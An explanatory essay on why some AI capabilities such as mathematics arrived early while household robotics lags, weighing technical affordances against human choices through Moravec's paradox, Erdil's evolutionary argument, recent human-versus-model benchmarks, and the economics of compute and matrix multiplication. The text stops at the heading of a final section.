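# Why some AI capabilities came early and others proved costly: the roles of technique and human choice

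## Two explanations for the order in which AI abilities appeared

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines for tasks people do by thinking and perceiving, such as playing chess, translating a letter or driving a car. Machines became good at these tasks at very different times, and the order has repeatedly surprised the people who build them. There are two broad explanations for this order. The first is that the computers, data and methods of each period made some abilities easy to build and put others out of reach. The second is that researchers, funders and companies chose which abilities to pursue and test, and held firm views about what ought to be hard.

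The contrast was especially sharp at the end of 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers thin out among the whole numbers, was proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, and mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step of an argument follows from earlier ones. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its shared library of mathematics, certified that the proof is correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

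Household robots were in a very different state. At that year's World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Yet the engineer Wai-keung Fung pointed out in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot could reliably do the laundry from basket to ironing board. Some companies think they are close. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reported on a San Francisco firm that is betting on humanoid cleaners. But robots have folded shirts in demonstrations for some time, and a demonstration is weak evidence of how a machine will perform in everyday use. A capability here means a kind of task that an AI system can do at a stated level of reliability. By that standard, folding shirts in a prepared room and doing laundry in a family home are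 separate capabilities, and they may arrive years apart.

### How present AI systems learn

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many connected units that do simple arithmetic. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a signal to other units. A program sets the weights automatically through training. The network produces an output, and the program measures how far it is from the desired one, works out which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts it slightly. After an enormous number of these corrections, the network does something useful, and researchers call it a model. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model.

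Two forms of training matter most here. One is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of existing data, usually text, before anyone trains it for particular uses. The model predicts the next word in a passage and is corrected using the actual next word, so no person has to mark the answers. Pretraining does, however, require a very large stock of already recorded data.

In reinforcement learning, the system makes its own attempts at a task, a person or a verifier scores each one, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to high scores. A verifier is a procedure, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, that scores attempts without human judgment. This kind of training goes fastest where attempts use few resources and high scores are hard to get without doing the task well. A failed proof uses a little electricity, while a robot that fails to load a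 dishwasher can break a plate, and someone has to reset the kitchen before it tries again.

Researchers compare the finished models on benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A model can learn without a benchmark, but its makers will find it hard to notice an improvement that no benchmark measures, or to prove it to others.

### Technical affordance and human bias

A technical affordance is what an available technique, machine or data source makes easy or cheap to build, whatever its users would prefer. Pretraining on a large stock of digital text makes fluent writing easy to build, and would do so even if every AI researcher cared only about robots. Affordances come in degrees, and a sufficiently rich and determined sponsor can often build what existing tools make difficult, so the claim is only that easy things tend to come first.

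Human bias is the influence of people's preferences and assumptions on the record of progress. The term does not imply unfairness or error here, so a preference for curing cancer over winning at draughts counts as a bias. It acts in three places, with quite different effects.

People choose which problems to work on and which methods to try. Of the three human influences, only this one directly changes which abilities exist. Early AI researchers put much of their effort into chess because they considered it one of the hardest and most distinctively human activities, and machines accordingly got good at it. People also choose which tasks to measure, which can change the apparent order without changing the real one. A sprint time is easy to report in a headline. Fung would prefer to know how long a household robot can keep working before someone has to step in, and ranking robots that way might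 give very different results from those in Beijing. People's expectations also matter, because an ability is "early" or "late" only relative to a forecast. Some of the puzzle about the order may therefore come from how people made their forecasts.

The three overlap. When researchers expect a problem to be hopeless, they avoid it, and the lack of progress then seems to confirm their expectation.

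In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examines the old maxim that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. He argues that the maxim reflects which problems AI researchers find worth their time and cannot predict what machines will do next. But he gives technical explanations for particular cases. He writes that computer vision had to wait for a breakthrough around 2012 because it required graphics chips, and that legal reasoning may lag behind chess because nothing can grade millions of legal arguments instantly and accurately. These views are compatible, since bias in researchers' choice of problems may produce the general pattern that people think they see across all tasks, while technical conditions determine when a particular capability arrives.

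### Developing, running and checking

"Expensive" is also ambiguous. Developing a capability takes research, data and training compute, which the developer mostly pays for once. Each use then adds running costs, such as chips and electricity for a language model, plus motors, batteries and repairs for a robot. Someone or something also has to check the output, and in many kinds of work this is the largest cost.

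A simple formula relates the three. Let *D* be the cost of development, *N* the number of acceptable results the system will ever produce, *r* the cost of running one attempt, *c* the cost of checking it, and *p* the probability that an attempt is good. An acceptable result takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so its cost is

*D*/*N* + (*r* + *c*)/*p*.

Suppose an attempt costs $1 to run and succeeds one time in ten. If an expert charges $50 to check each attempt, each good result costs $510, plus its share of development costs. If a program checks each attempt for a cent, the $510 falls to about $10, even though the model is no more capable. The formula also assumes that failed attempts do no harm, which is reasonable for a proof but optimistic for a robot that could break the dishes it carries.

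A capability can therefore arrive early and still take a lot of work to use. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Riemann proof took Alpöge months of expert guidance, whereas OpenAI, a rival company, got most of the 377 mathematical results it released in October from a single prompt each. The work of checking a result also depends on what the user wants to know. Checking that the Riemann proof was correct was quick. Dozens of people compiled the code within a day, and several independently written programs confirmed it. Understanding the proof will probably take much longer. Alpöge published no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes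 how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a mathematician, talk about it.

*For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes Neo, a soft-bodied robot that the company 1X designed to unload dishwashers and water plants. Neo moves slowly, runs for four hours on a charge and still needs human help. Its running cost includes the labor of whoever provides that help and whoever watches to see when it is needed.

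### The counterfactual test

To separate affordance from bias, one has to ask whether the order would have changed if researchers had had different goals but the same tools, and whether it would have changed if they had had the same goals but different tools. Bias explains the order if only different goals would have changed it, and affordance explains it if only different tools would have. Often the answer to both questions is yes, and then it is useful to ask how large a change in goals or in tools would have been needed.

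Nobody can rerun the history of computing, so the evidence has to come from cases that resemble one of these experiments. Some abilities attracted money and talent for decades and still came late, which suggests that wanting them was not enough. The strongest evidence for bias comes from methods that went unused for years although the means to try them existed, and then worked soon after somebody tried them. In other cases, tools arrived for reasons unrelated to AI and new abilities soon followed. The tools had changed in these cases, while what AI researchers wanted had stayed roughly the same.

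All such evidence is hard to interpret because researchers have careers to think about and tend to want to work on problems that look feasible. If most of them work on language and few on laundry, that may reflect their taste or a sensible judgment about which problem can be solved. Counting papers or dollars can't distinguish these explanations. That requires independent evidence of how hard the neglected problem was.

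### Three older theories of technical change

The dispute is much older than AI. Technological determinism is, roughly, the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and that society adapts to it. Critics mostly use the term to dismiss other people's claims. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to make it more useful by treating determinism as a family of claims that differ on how independent technology is and how much power it has to shape society. He also argued that determinists and their opponents can both be right at different scales. A historian who follows one laboratory for five years will find choices everywhere, but many of those choices cancel out over a century and a whole continent. The mechanism Dafoe proposed is economic and military competition, which narrows the paths societies can take because those who decline a useful technology lose ground to those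 who adopt it. This fits AI companies rather well, since a firm that dislikes a cheap and effective method will soon face a rival willing to use it. But preferences still matter, because competition can only select among methods that somebody has tried, and it favors those that customers and generals will pay for.

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) instead emphasised human choices. Their approach, the social construction of technology, treats development as an alternation of variation and selection, in which "relevant social groups" decide what counts as a problem and so what counts as a solution. Their main example is the bicycle. In the 1880s the high-wheeled "penny-farthing" had serious rivals that in hindsight look like failed detours from the path to the modern bicycle. Manufacturers sold some of these rivals commercially, while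 Lawson's "Bicyclette", which later histories treated as a step towards the modern bicycle, failed in the market. Pinch and Bijker concluded that the successful stages "are not the only possible ones". Histories of AI that describe a smooth progression from the first neural networks to current models should be read with the same caution.

Dunlop offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists did not mind vibration, and few people liked how the tyre looked. According to the teaching notes in UMSL's *The Social Construction*, it won acceptance because it turned out to be faster. Social constructivists take this as proof that groups of users, not a natural process, decided the outcome. A public indifferent to speed might indeed have rejected the tyre, but the tyre really was faster, and agreement among cyclists could not have made it so. Its success depended on both what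 users wanted and what the technology could do, and the same is probably true of most AI capabilities.

Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to make later departures from them harder. The economist Brian Arthur gave the idea a mathematical form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In a small version with invented numbers, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them value A ten points above B, and the other half value B ten points above A. Each purchase makes the purchased technology one point better for everyone who comes later. At first people buy the one they prefer, but chance eventually puts one technology more than ten purchases ahead. If that technology is A, even buyers who prefer B now do better with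 A, so everyone buys A from then on. If the same buyers had arrived in a different order, B could have taken the whole market instead.

Arthur showed that such a market can settle on a technology that is not the most efficient one, that the winner cannot be predicted from supply and demand, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may fail to undo the result. Expectations can make this worse, since buyers who expect a technology to win adopt it sooner. Railways are one example, because a track gauge is worth more to a railway the more of its neighbours use it, as the encyclopedia article *Path dependence* explains. Arthur had already found, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), that the outcome can be inefficient even when every individual choice is perfectly rational. This is hard to explain as a simple contest between affordance and bias, because the winner in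 this model depends on the order in which buyers arrive, not on the initial tools or the buyers' preferences. The winner's advantage is real once it exists, so a latecomer who chooses A is responding to an affordance that earlier choices created.

### Affordances are made by people

The same is true of the tools of AI. The graphics chips that made it practical to train large neural networks came out of the video game market, where players wanted smoother pictures. Language models learn from text that people wrote for encyclopedias, software manuals and arguments on web forums, mostly with no thought of training AI. AI researchers had not asked for the chips or the text, and both would have existed even if the researchers had wanted different things. They therefore count as technical affordances, independent of researchers' preferences, although they depended heavily on the choices of gamers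 and web users.

The counterfactual test therefore has to specify a date and a group of people. Cheap graphics chips were a given for AI researchers in 2012, if we hold their tools fixed, but for the whole computer industry from 1980 onwards they were the result of what millions of customers chose to buy. The line between what is given and what is chosen has also moved since 2012, because chip companies now design hardware specifically for neural networks, so what AI researchers wanted a few years ago partly determines what the next group can do cheaply.

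## Does difficulty for people predict difficulty for machines?

The best-known rule about the order in which AI gained its abilities is Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but that making them see and move as well as a one-year-old child was very hard and perhaps impossible. People often retell this as the much broader maxim that Narayanan disputes, that tasks hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse.

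Moravec recounted in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that computers were proving theorems in logic and geometry and solving calculus problems by 1965. These programs did about as well as first-year university students. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Surprisingly, the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

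Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain evolved to do both efficiently. We see so well that it feels effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought it feels difficult because people are not very good at it. He estimated that an average computer of 1991 was roughly a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

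Moravec's paradox gives the order in which capabilities arrive but not the dates, and it did not make Moravec a reliable forecaster of robots. He expected general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, including some that would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he looked back on his earlier forecasts and thought the near-term ones had held up well with "one big exception", the missing household robot.

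### Erdil's argument from the size of the genome

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, published a more careful version of the argument in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (December 2024). Erdil agreed that evolution was the main explanation but pointed out that a skill's age can't fully explain how hard it is for machines. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

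Erdil compared how much information the brain and the genome can store. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and he treated each as roughly equivalent to one weight in an artificial neural network. At one byte per weight, that is 100 terabytes. The human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil put at 400 megabytes, though at two bits per base pair it comes to 750. On either figure, the brain's connections hold more than 100,000 times as much information as the genome, so genes can't specify the strength of every connection. Erdil concluded that they specify the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and that experience sets the rest. On this view, evolution tuned the brain's design and learning method, and the equivalent of a company training a model happens within each person's life, starting at birth.

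If each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second, similar to a single H100, a widely used AI chip. A person turns 30 after roughly a billion seconds, by which time the brain has done 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Leading AI systems in 2024 were already trained with at least this much compute and far more data than a person ever takes in. Erdil argued that these systems would have been superhuman if they had learned as efficiently as brains do. They were not, so the brain must have better algorithms, at least for some tasks.

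He expected those tasks to meet two conditions. The skill must be old enough for natural selection to have improved it, and being better at it must have helped animals survive and reproduce. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Communication meets only the first, because an animal that communicates well gains little when the rest of its species communicates badly. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent to meet the first. Machines should therefore match people first on tasks where the brain's algorithms have no great advantage and where a model can train on much more data than anyone sees in a lifetime.

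Erdil also explained why this order surprises us. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, and strong natural selection for an ability shrinks that gap. Genes don't make anyone's metabolism ten times as efficient as the average, but Erdil thought they could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. Mathematics therefore looks harder than walking. In his view, people rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than controlling muscles, when the true order is the opposite. He concluded that, as a rule of thumb, among tasks that take people equally long to learn, those with the widest gap between the best and the median person should be automated first.

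The rule fails for noughts and crosses, since almost any adult can learn never to lose, and a very simple program can play just as well. People can vary little in a skill because evolution has perfected it or because there is little to learn. Erdil offered his rule as one signal among many, and it probably works only for skills we already know are complicated.

A more basic objection concerns what a small genome can hold. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador had drawn a nearly opposite conclusion from the same mismatch in size. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he argued that most animal behaviour comes from wiring present at birth, which the genome stores in compressed form, and that this wiring lets young animals learn so quickly. A later paper, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, develops the hypothesis that squeezing a brain's circuits through a small genome favours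 simple patterns that can be reused in many places, much as a short knitting pattern can describe a large jumper.

Zador's view is consistent with Erdil's ordering, because evolution would still have prepared people best for old and useful skills. But it changes what engineers might need to match human vision. If people see well partly because they are born knowing things about the visual world, enough recorded images might make up for machines' lack of that knowledge, whereas engineers would have to discover a superior learning method if that were the reason.

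### A negative correlation from selection alone

Arvind Narayanan thinks the pattern may need no biological explanation. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* sorts tasks into four groups by whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Programmers solve thousands of tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright a picture is, but nobody remarks on them. Tasks that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or reading undeciphered ancient scripts, attract little serious work because there is little progress to report. Researchers mostly talk about the other two groups. Playing football is a good challenge for AI because we know it can be done, and searching the web is worth perfecting because people are so bad at it. Anyone who looks only at these two groups will find that the tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa.

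This is a selection effect, a pattern produced by which cases people looked at and not by the cases themselves. A small example shows how strong it can be. Correlation here runs from 1, when people and machines find exactly the same tasks easy, to −1, when each finds easy exactly what the other finds hard. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each of the four groups. Knowing that a task is easy for people then tells you nothing about machines, and the correlation is 0. Now suppose researchers keep discussing all 50 mismatched tasks, but only 5 that are easy for both and 5 that are hard for both. With *a* tasks in each matching group and *b* in each mismatched group, the correlation is

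(*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*),

which gives (5 − 25)/(5 + 25), or about −0.67. If they drop the matching tasks altogether, it falls to −1. No task has become easier or harder for anyone.

If Narayanan is right, the general maxim comes largely from human bias about which tasks are worth discussing. I would not take the objection further than that.

The equal groups of 25 are an assumption, and we have no complete list of tasks to calculate the true figure from. The mismatched cases are also real, even if people selected them. Computers in the 1970s proved theorems while robots struggled with blocks, and that difference needs an explanation however many dull tasks people left out.

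### An exam made of questions that models had failed

A recent benchmark shows that some questions easy for people are hard for machines, and that selecting for such questions can easily exaggerate the mismatch. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to write questions that people find easy and leading models still get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The team kept a candidate question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries and the failure would strike people as absurd. Four people then attempted each remaining question without tools, and the team kept those that at least three solved. After further checks and the addition of close variants, the exam had 544 questions in 136 groups of four.

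The best five of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then applied a much stricter standard, which required a model to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. By that standard, the same five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of about 86%.

Scores inevitably drop somewhat when one error in 16 attempts counts as failure. GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model, erred on 2.2% of single attempts. If those errors had been random, it would have completed only about 70% of the groups without a mistake. It completed 92.4% because it tended to fail the same few questions repeatedly. Users can avoid such errors more easily than random ones once they know which questions cause them, but asking the model again will rarely correct them.

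Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and miscounting objects. The 73% figure is slightly less striking given that 58% of the questions included an image, but extra reasoning also helped much less with vision than with symbols. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score under the strict standard rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. The weakness is shrinking, however. GPT-6 Astra scored 74% on vision under that standard, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90%.

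An exam built this way can show that certain failures exist and whether newer models still have them. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the results don't just repeat the failures used to choose the questions. But because the questions were chosen this way, the exam can't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable than models. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' single-try scores, and Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the repeated version.

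The same caution applies to the exam's most striking figure, a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest areas. But the team looked for questions that seemed easy for people and discarded those that no model failed. This selection produces the two kinds of omission Narayanan describes, which push a correlation downwards.

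### Comparisons that began elsewhere

Studies not designed to find machine failures give more mixed results. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on six tests that psychologists had designed for children. The tests that were harder for the children were generally harder for the models too, and the agreement was closer for more capable models. A notable exception was recognising a rotated shape, where every model did about as well as guessing.

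Long office tasks also tend to be hard for both people and machines. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 professional computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Two leading models completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found weaker agreement between reasoning models and programmers over which pieces of deliberately confusing code were hard to follow, with correlations of roughly 0.24 to 0.30.

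The paradox reappears on other sets of tasks. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 language models on chores that economists use to make experimental subjects work for their pay. The models were perfect at addition but poor at counting the zeros in a large grid, although economists regard addition as more demanding. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting tangled loops, the best model answered 10.6% of the questions correctly, while people averaged 96.1%. However, only three people took the exam, and it came out in July, before the latest models.

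*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) helps to reconcile these results. The researchers gave people and three AI models 100 puzzles, 20 each of five kinds. They measured difficulty by how long people took to reach a correct answer and by how much reasoning text a model produced before giving one. Within each kind, puzzles that were harder for people were generally harder for the models too, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, however, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles were the hardest kind for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest kind for the models and easier than average for people.

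Human difficulty seems to predict machine difficulty fairly well among tasks of the same kind and poorly between kinds. A bigger maze is more work for any solver, but whether mazes are harder than sums depends on how the solver is equipped, and people and language models are equipped very differently. Erdil's theory is about these differences, so a positive correlation within one kind of task is not evidence against it. The correlation is evidence against the popular maxim, which does not separate comparisons within a kind from comparisons between kinds.

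### Erdil's forecasts after two years

Erdil expected AI to automate four areas early, at least in part: the abstract side of mathematics and scientific research, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expected AI to take longer to automate work that relies on perception and dexterity, such as plumbing, car repair and surgery.

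Erdil's forecast for mathematics is his clearest success. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came less than two years after he wrote, and the results that OpenAI released a month before the proof show that it was not an isolated achievement. An influential study of jobs had treated the need for scientific skills as a reason to expect a task to resist language models. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Erdil argued that it was a reason to expect the opposite, because people have no highly efficient algorithms for scientific reasoning. Events in mathematics have favoured his view. His forecast for software also looks right, and Kelly and colleagues describe leading models as reaching breakthrough-level performance in mathematics, programming and science.

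Art and management are harder to grade, because "partially automated" has no agreed meaning in either. Programs could already produce pictures when Erdil made his list, so that forecast was partly true from the start. He predicted that AI would make managers more productive but that people would keep the jobs for social and legal reasons, so the continued existence of managers is not evidence against him. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) used AI models to score some 19,000 American work tasks on criteria drawn from Erdil's theory, and management and science ranked among the most exposed. The index is useful for seeing what the theory implies, but it is based on scores from AI models rather than data on what has happened to the jobs.

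The forecast about physical work has held so far, judging by the laundry-folding robots. But it was likely to hold for two years, since few people in 2024 expected a robot plumber by 2026. Self-driving cars fit the forecast less well, because driving demands constant perception and they are already on public roads, although Waymo began testing there more than 15 years ago.

Good forecasts also do not prove the evolutionary explanation behind them. Mathematics and programming are recent skills, but they also come with large amounts of text and answers that a computer can check, so someone could have made much the same list without considering evolution. Vision is a better test because it is an old skill with vast numbers of recorded images, and the evidence from it is mixed. Machines became good at recognising objects after the breakthrough of 2012, which suggests that data and chips can make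 up for a great deal of evolution. Yet the models of 2026 still make most of their elementary mistakes on images, as one would expect from Erdil's theory.

### Narayanan's claims after eleven months

In January 2026, Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved". He also said that much of his work rested on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. In mathematics, that idea now looks wrong. Mathematics could be considered a closed domain like chess because its rules settle whether a proof is valid, but those rules give little help in finding one, as the long search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed. That proof still depended on expert guidance, but most of OpenAI's October results needed very little.

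His claim about messy professional work has better support, at least as of June, when the best agent in *OSWorld 2.0* fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. Agents were especially weak when they had to infer information missing from the instructions or keep track of many items as circumstances changed. Stronger models have appeared since then.

Narayanan's suggestion about verifiers has held up much better than his general scepticism. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* notes that law lacks an instant grader. Mathematics has one in proof checkers, and reasoning advanced most dramatically there. The suggestion therefore helps to explain the success that his broader claim did not predict. Law is harder to assess, because the lack of a grader, which would slow training, also makes it hard to measure how good the models have become.

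A shortage of verifiers cannot explain every failure, however. Miscounting caused 23% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, yet feedback on counting should be plentiful and easy to produce. Counting the objects in a picture has a single correct answer, and a program can generate endless pictures with known counts.

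## Cheap computation and the methods that suit it

The cost of computation has fallen enormously over the history of AI, and two influential essays argue that this had a large effect on which methods succeeded. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that can use more and more compute eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, argued that an idea can succeed because it suits the available machines and software, and that a good idea can look like a failure because it doesn't suit them.

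### Sutton's four cases

A chess program can choose its moves by following advice that strong players give each other, such as keeping the king sheltered, or by searching through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on. Most computer-chess researchers preferred to build in human understanding of the game, but Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mainly on very deep search. Sutton recalls that the disappointed researchers dismissed this as brute force and objected that people do not play chess that way. Deep Blue also judged positions using features that its engineers had chosen with help from grandmasters, so its victory owed a little more to human chess knowledge than Sutton's summary suggests.

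Go followed about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using knowledge of the game to avoid searching. The programs that succeeded combined search with self-play, in which a program plays against itself many times and learns to estimate who is likely to win from any position.

In the 1970s DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a sequence of unseen states. These entrants used recordings to estimate how likely each state was to follow another and to produce a given sound. The statistical approach won, and the neural networks that later replaced it use even less human knowledge and more compute.

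Early vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges, tube-like shapes or other hand-designed features. By 2019, neural networks had replaced these programs. The networks' designers built in only a few general assumptions about images, chiefly convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position so the network can recognise a cat anywhere in the frame.

Sutton thinks researchers keep making this mistake because they plan as if their compute were fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that compute per dollar doubles every two years, and that expert knowledge makes a program perform as well as a plain one with eight times the compute. The plain program needs three doublings, or six years, to catch up, so a researcher on a three-year project gets better results to publish by adding knowledge. Sutton accepts that a program could in principle use both knowledge and growing compute.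 But he argues that in practice the two compete for researchers' time, and that built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra compute harder to use.

On this account, researchers' preferences can shape a field for years, but over decades cheaper compute matters more. But Sutton chose his own examples, and they suit his argument. A game gives a program a perfect simulator in which to search and practise, and speech and images are easy to record in bulk. Household chores offer neither advantage to the same degree. The lesson is also a better guide to which kind of method will win than to when a capability will arrive, since programs using search and learning mastered Go two decades after programs using search mastered chess.

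Human preference also influenced when a computer first beat the human chess champion. According to Hooker, most attempts to build specialised supercomputers for research failed commercially because ordinary chips improved so fast that they soon caught up. Chess was an exception because the prestige of beating a champion attracted corporate sponsors, who paid for an amount of compute that few other problems received.

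### The arithmetic of matrix multiplication

A chip's speed depends on how many operations it can do per second and how quickly it can fetch numbers from memory. Fetching is slow compared with arithmetic, so a method runs fast if the chip can do a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches and do many of the operations at the same time.

Matrix multiplication meets both conditions unusually well. A matrix is a grid of numbers. To get one entry of the product of two *n*-by-*n* matrices, a computer takes a row of the first and a column of the second, multiplies them pair by pair and adds up the results, which takes about 2*n* operations. The product has *n*² entries, so the whole job takes about 2*n*³ operations. The two original matrices and the product contain 3*n*² numbers between them, so the number of operations per number is

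2*n*³/3*n*² = 2*n*/3.

Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes 2 billion operations on 3 million numbers, or about 667 operations per number. No entry of the product depends on any other, so a chip can calculate thousands of them at once.

*How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* works through an example where *n* is 4,092. The calculation takes 137 billion operations and must move at least 268 megabytes to and from memory, or more than 500 operations per byte.

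By contrast, multiplying two lists of *n* numbers pair by pair and adding up the results takes about 2*n* operations on 2*n* numbers, or one per number, however long the lists are. JAX's *All About Rooflines*, a guide to Google's AI chips, puts this at half an operation per byte. The part of Google's TPU v5p chip that does such work needs about three operations per byte to stay busy, so it would sit idle roughly five-sixths of the time until data arrived from memory.

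The number of operations a neural network does per number fetched depends on how many examples it processes together. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each has a million weights, which form a matrix. If the network processes a single picture, it uses each weight once, and the chip does only about two operations per number fetched. If it processes 1,000 pictures together, the pictures form a second matrix and the figure rises to 667. Training on a large collection of examples allows this batching. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* lists several common types of network layer that rely on matrix multiplication.

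The processor cores in an ordinary computer are good at long and varied sequences of instructions, while a graphics chip, or GPU, does many simple calculations at once. Chip makers have since added units to GPUs that only multiply small matrices. NVIDIA's A100 chip has 432 of these units, each doing 512 operations per clock cycle. At 1.41 billion cycles per second, its peak speed is 312 trillion operations per second, according to course notes from the University of Washington. Networks whose calculations do not fit these units, including networks with most of their connections removed, cannot reach that speed.

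### Graphics chips and the vision results of 2012

Hooker uses an experiment at Google to illustrate what graphics chips changed. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million images from the internet. Training took three days on 16,000 processor cores across 1,000 machines. Some units learned to respond to human faces and others to cats, although none of the images were labelled.

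*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013), which Hooker says solved the same task a year later, used three servers, each with four graphics chips and two four-core processors, for a total of 12 graphics chips and 24 cores. Hooker's figures of four graphics chips and two cores are too low, though the change was still large. The Register (2013) put the cost of Google's equipment at about $1 million and that of the new system at about $20,000. Ordinary processors could therefore train such a network, but few researchers could afford enough of them.

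Coates and colleagues also changed the network to suit the chips. In the original design, each unit took input from its own small patch of the image, which left most of the weight matrix empty. Their first program for this design ran at 300 billion operations per second on chips capable of more than a trillion. They then grouped the units into blocks, with all the units in a block taking input from the same patch, so the chip could treat each block as a small, full matrix. This raised the speed of the main calculations to between 700 and 885 billion operations per second.

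However, a larger network did not improve the results of Coates and colleagues. Their best face-detecting unit was 88.2% accurate in a network with 1.8 billion weights and 86.5% accurate in one with 11 billion. Accuracy for cats fell from 73.0% to 69.4%. They concluded that they had not yet found a combination of method and network design that made good use of the larger scale. Sutton's argument concerns methods that keep improving with more compute, which this one apparently did not do in 2013.

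A much smaller network had already produced the breakthrough in vision. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017; first published in 2012) describes a network with 60 million weights that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The researchers trained it on 1.2 million hand-labelled images from the ImageNet collection. Its first choice was wrong for 37.5% of the test images, and the right answer was missing from its top five choices for 17.0%. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a version of the network had a top-five error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

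The 2012 network needed convolution, a large set of human labels and several improvements in training technique, and cheap parallel arithmetic made it practical to combine them. It ran on two graphics chips, so it did not win by using the most hardware.

### Winning the hardware lottery

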